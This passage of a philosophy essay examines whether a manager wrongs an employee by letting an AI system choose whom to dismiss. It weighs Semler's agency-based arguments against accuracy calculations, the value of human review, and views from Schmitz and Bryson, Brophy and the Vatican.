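2. Only a moral agent can perform a moral action.
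3. So anyone who hands such a decision to a non-agent replaces a moral action with something that isn't one.
4. Doing this is wrong, even if the decision turns out to be correct.

The assistant forms beliefs about the two employees and intends to choose fairly, so his choice is an action. On Semler's view, the system has no beliefs or intentions, so its selection is mere behaviour, like ice on the pavement making someone slip. The argument doesn't depend on that view. A dog that "chose" an employee by running up to her would be acting, but not performing a moral action, and Camilla still shouldn't leave the decision to it.

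Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, 2015) reach a similar conclusion about weapons that select their own targets. They argue that machines cannot act for the right reasons, and that morality sometimes requires the right intentions. Unlike Semler, they think such weapons do act in some morally significant sense, and point out that a bullet that chose its targets would be very different from an ordinary one. Semler replies that a hurricane is more like an agent than a gust of wind, but that its greater complexity doesn't make it an agent.

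Reasons clearly matter in dismissals. Suppose the assistant correctly picks the employee who ought to go, but only because she once refused to have dinner with him. He has wronged her, even though a fair process would have had the same result. The system has no such bad reasons. It may have no good ones either, but it takes a further argument to show that deciding without reasons also wrongs the employee. Semler looks for that argument in what the employee and Camilla each lose.

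### Harm without wrongdoing

Suppose the system picks Fabiana, and she believes her colleague should have gone instead. If the assistant had picked her, she could have accused him of treating her unjustly. The system has no duties to break, so it can harm her but can't wrong her. Semler compares this to the case of Marcel, who falls and breaks his arm. If an angry passer-by pushed him, he can demand an apology, compensation, and an acknowledgement that he didn't deserve it, but if the wind knocked him over, he can't demand anything from it. The philosopher Eggert uses the name "bad luck approach" for the idea that machines harm us only as lightning does, and finds the idea unsatisfying.

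Semler argues that nobody can respect Fabiana's right to a fair decision if nobody is in a position to violate it, so Camilla makes that right trivial when she deliberately leaves the choice to a system. If the company had gone bankrupt and everyone had lost their jobs, nobody would have disrespected Fabiana, but Camilla's choice is deliberate. One objection is that Fabiana is better off suffering bad luck than being wronged, just as Marcel would probably rather break his arm in a gale than have someone break it on purpose. But people value promises even though a broken promise wrongs them, and a friend who never promised anything, so as never to break a promise, would deprive us of something.

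The comparison with promises is less helpful than it seems. A promise is valuable largely because it makes the friend more likely to turn up, whereas Camilla's system is by assumption just as likely as the assistant to choose correctly. Fabiana lacks somebody who considers her case and owes her a fair hearing. That seems worth something, but it is hard to say how much. The comparison with bankruptcy works better, but it creates a difficulty for Semler. The two cases differ because Camilla chose to use the system, which suggests that Fabiana does have somebody to accuse.

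### Whether Camilla is answerable

Semler accepts that Fabiana may have a complaint against Camilla, but thinks it can only be that Camilla let a system decide, whereas Fabiana wants to complain that somebody dismissed her by mistake. Even if Camilla, the developers and everyone else involved shared the responsibility, none of them would have made that mistake.

This reply seems too quick, because people often act through mechanisms, and we usually count the results as their doing, especially results they could foresee. If a landowner sets a mantrap and it breaks a trespasser's leg, the trespasser can complain that the landowner broke his leg, not only that he set a trap. Semler also explains delegating to a coin as committing oneself to act on the result. If using the system involves the same commitment, then Camilla performs the act of dismissing Fabiana when she sends the letter.

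Semler could answer that the landowner wanted to hurt trespassers, but Camilla wanted a fair result and had excellent evidence that the system would produce one. If the system overlooks Fabiana's best year of sales, Fabiana can't say that Camilla overlooked it, since Camilla never looked at the sales, and it wasn't careless to rely on a system with a good record. This case best supports Semler. But careful people make blameless mistakes too. If the assistant misses the same year because somebody misfiled the records, Fabiana may still say that he treated her unjustly, but she can hardly blame him. The two cases do differ, but less than being hurt by an assailant differs from being hurt by the wind.

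The worry about harms for which nobody is responsible is older than language models, and in 2004 Andreas Matthias called the problem a responsibility gap. If a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to foresee what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and nobody can blame the machine. Semler also mentions the opposite danger, that an employee can take the blame for a machine's decision that she had no power to change. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

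*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) denies that AI makes such gaps inevitable. It calls arrangements in which responsibility disappears "ethics sinks", and argues that they result from how people design the technology and the institution. A government office can keep records and make named officials answer for what a system does. If it doesn't, the people who set it up were negligent. This is convincing about who should answer for mistakes, but it doesn't show that the person who answers for a mistake is the one who made it, which is what Semler wants for Fabiana.

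But human institutions often fail to provide that too. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which civil servants give up some of their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. Many companies have used the rule "last in, first out" to choose whom to dismiss. Under that rule, nobody asks whether Fabiana deserves to stay. She can't accuse the manager who looked up her starting date of misjudging her, though she can attack the rule and the people who adopted it. If this is acceptable, an employer may let something other than a person's judgement settle even a serious matter. The rule's one advantage over Camilla's system is that Fabiana can read it and see exactly why she was chosen.

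### What delegation does to the delegator

Semler's other argument uses an imagined world, called Moral Shrinking, in which AI systems are so reliable that people hand over all their moral decisions. The few moral actions left to people are mostly those of setting up the systems. Semler thinks this would be worse than our world even if people took full responsibility for every outcome, because moral action is valuable in itself. Semler compares giving it up to avoid wronging anyone with giving up relationships to avoid heartbreak. This doesn't mean that more moral action is always better; for example, making 101 promises isn't better than making 100. One might object that choosing to delegate is itself a moral decision, but Semler answers that people would be exchanging hard decisions for an easy one.

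Most of us would probably find Moral Shrinking a sad way to live. But the example shows less about Camilla, who delegates one decision and still has many others to make. She would avoid that decision just as completely by asking her assistant, as Semler partly concedes in a footnote, although the assistant would at least perform a moral action in her place. It would also be strange to tell Fabiana that she lost her job because of a less accurate method, used because Camilla needed to exercise her moral agency.

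Delegation may do more damage by making it easier to behave badly. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and a recipient, and could choose to involve an AI. Those who involved it gave the recipient significantly less. The two groups may have differed to begin with, but people who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, and one would expect them to give more. People who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it. The researchers conclude that AI gives people an easy way to offload responsibility. If so, Camilla may be more willing to dismiss somebody when she doesn't have to choose who it is. Semler discusses "agency laundering", in which people deliberately use a complicated technology to appear not to be responsible.

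Some decisions seem wrong to delegate to anybody. Semler's example is choosing a partner's birthday present, where part of the obligation is to choose it oneself. The woman's decision about her father may be like this. If so, she shouldn't leave it to either the program or her wise friend, so the program's lack of moral agency isn't what makes delegating the decision wrong.

### When the system is more accurate

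Semler stipulates that Camilla's assistant and her system are equally accurate. Suppose instead that 1,000 companies each have to dismiss one of two employees, one of whom ought to stay. People dismiss the wrong one in 10% of cases, and the system does so in 4%. Leaving the decision to people would then lead to 100 unjust dismissals, 60 more than if the system decided.

Whether answerability is worth that depends partly on who benefits from it. Perhaps the only people who lose anything are those whom the system wrongly dismisses, because they can't accuse whoever made the choice. Let an unjust dismissal be 1 unit bad, and let having nobody to accuse add *c* units. The total is 100 if people decide and 40(1 + *c*) if the system does, so the system is worse only if

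40(1 + *c*) > 100, which means *c* > 1.5.

Having nobody to accuse would have to be one and a half times as bad as unjustly losing one's job, which is very hard to believe.

Semler's argument about respect suggests that everyone loses something, including the 960 employees whom the system correctly keeps. If so, a loss of more than 0.06 units to each of the 1,000 would outweigh the 60 additional dismissals. (The threshold is 0.03 if we also count the 1,000 employees who ought to go.) An employee who deserves to stay can ask herself whether she would accept a 10% risk of losing her job, rather than a 4% risk, to have a person decide. Some might, but most people with a mortgage probably wouldn't.

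Being able to complain also has a practical benefit, because complaints can lead to mistakes being corrected. Suppose an appeal panel reverses 70% of unjust dismissals and never reverses a just one. If employees can appeal only against decisions made by people, 30 unjust dismissals remain, fewer than the system's 40. But a company can allow appeals against the system's decisions too, which would leave only 12. So this benefit requires people who will listen to complaints and can act on them, but it doesn't require a person to make the first decision.

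The averages don't show who bears the mistakes. The people's 100 mistakes might be scattered, while the system's 40 might all affect employees who had taken long sick leave. The system would then treat a whole group unjustly, which could be worse even though it makes fewer mistakes. If every employer used the same system, someone it misjudged once might also lose her next job for the same reason. Schmitz and Bryson raise a related worry about government. Officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and some question or report bad instructions, so an office that replaces them with one technology may lose this protection.

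It would also be hard to find out that the system is wrong only 4% of the time, because nobody has a complete list of unjust dismissals. Employment tribunals rule only on the cases that people bring, and a company that tests its system against its managers' past decisions measures how well the system imitates the managers. The credentials problem therefore makes the case for delegating weaker in practice than in the example.

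### Whether a signature is enough

An obvious compromise is for the system to recommend and Camilla to approve. If she reads the files, considers what each employee would say, and is ready to disagree, she makes the decision and the system is an adviser. If she receives 200 names at four o'clock and has signed them all by five, she has acted, but she hasn't judged whether Fabiana deserves to go. Her signature only makes her easier to blame, and if her employer gave her just that hour, she is in a moral crumple zone.

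Serious review may also increase the number of mistakes. Suppose reviewers catch half of the system's 40 mistakes but wrongly overturn 5% of its 960 correct choices. They remove 20 mistakes and add 48, so 68 people unjustly lose their jobs. That is 28 more than if nobody had reviewed the decisions, but 32 fewer than if people had decided without the system. Someone who thinks that Fabiana is owed a human decision could reasonably accept the 28 extra mistakes. Reviewers who were better at telling when the system was wrong would reduce that number, perhaps to zero.

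Schmitz and Bryson recommend that people who work with the support of AI systems should be able to check that the systems are working correctly. They also want clear and just lines of human accountability, and they oppose using AI where it would make a bureaucracy less legitimate or less able to keep government stable. Under these recommendations, Camilla would need time, access to the files, and the power to say no without having to give more justification than she would for saying yes.

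### Reliable behaviour or a human task

Brophy would let a system make such decisions without asking whether it is a moral agent. Brophy assumes that language models lack moral agency, and proposes a functional standard, based only on what a system does. The system must reliably behave much as a human moral agent would, respond to the features of a case that matter, accept correction, and give the people affected satisfactory explanations. Brophy thinks a system that meets this standard, with adequate safeguards, can serve as a "causal proxy" for human moral action. Brophy's main example is a self-driving public bus, which has to respond to dangers on the road before anyone could approve its decisions.

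Camilla's system is assumed to meet most of this standard, so Brophy and Semler disagree about whether anything is still missing. Brophy sets responsibility aside, adding that it probably lies with designers, companies and regulators together. Setting it aside is reasonable for a test of whether a system behaves well, but it leaves Fabiana's question unanswered. The standard seems most plausible for the bus, where passengers mainly want to avoid being hurt, and less plausible for dismissals, where people also want somebody to hear them. Brophy admits that several of the capacities are hard to measure outside the laboratory.

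The Catholic Church takes nearly the opposite view. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) holds that, between a human and a machine, only the human is truly a moral agent, because only the human decides freely, accepts the consequences and can follow a conscience. It doesn't rule out using AI in decisions, but it requires human decision-makers to keep ultimate responsibility. It also holds that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated. On this view, Camilla is responsible for Fabiana's dismissal and can't excuse herself by blaming the system.

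Pope Leo XIV took this further in his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo breaks new ground with encyclical on AI* (2026) quotes his statement that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation", since it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other person as a person. OSV News reports his demand that decisions influenced by algorithms, such as staff selection, be understandable, contestable and open to oversight.

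The Church bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image, but one can accept much of this without the theology. Leo's point about recognition resembles Semler's claim about respect and is open to the same doubt, because an executive who skims two files at the end of a long day may not recognise anybody as a person either. His practical demands are easier to defend. Fabiana could understand and contest a decision by a well-designed system, but might have no way to contest her manager's hunch.

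A system's lack of moral agency may also matter less than it appears. Semler imagines future systems that are full moral agents but feel nothing, and thinks it wouldn't matter whether such a system or a human mechanic decided to fix Mel's car first because her cat was ill. But it does seem to matter whether such a system or a human commander sends Eleanor, a soldier, on a mission that may kill her. A commander that feels nothing couldn't have the relationship with her that human commanders have with their soldiers. If that is right, making the system a moral agent wouldn't give Eleanor everything she is owed.

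### When delegation is acceptable

Semler thinks delegating to a non-agent is sometimes acceptable. An AI calendar may decide whose meeting comes first because little is at stake, even though this can raise small questions of fairness. Semler also allows delegation in rare "tragic choices", discussed by the philosopher John Danaher, in which every option leaves a moral stain and a person may be better off not choosing. This exception is harder to accept, since the people harmed by a tragic choice seem to have an especially strong claim that somebody should face it.

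People can also waive their claim to a human decision. Semler insists that this choice is Fabiana's and not Camilla's, and Fabiana might well prefer the system if it makes fewer mistakes. But her colleague has to agree too, and once there are budget cuts, their interests conflict. An employee who suspects she should be the one laid off has a better chance of keeping her job if a person decides, because people make more mistakes. The company would do better to ask all staff when they join whether they waive the claim, before anyone knows who will benefit from a mistake, and to tell them how often each method makes mistakes and how they could appeal.
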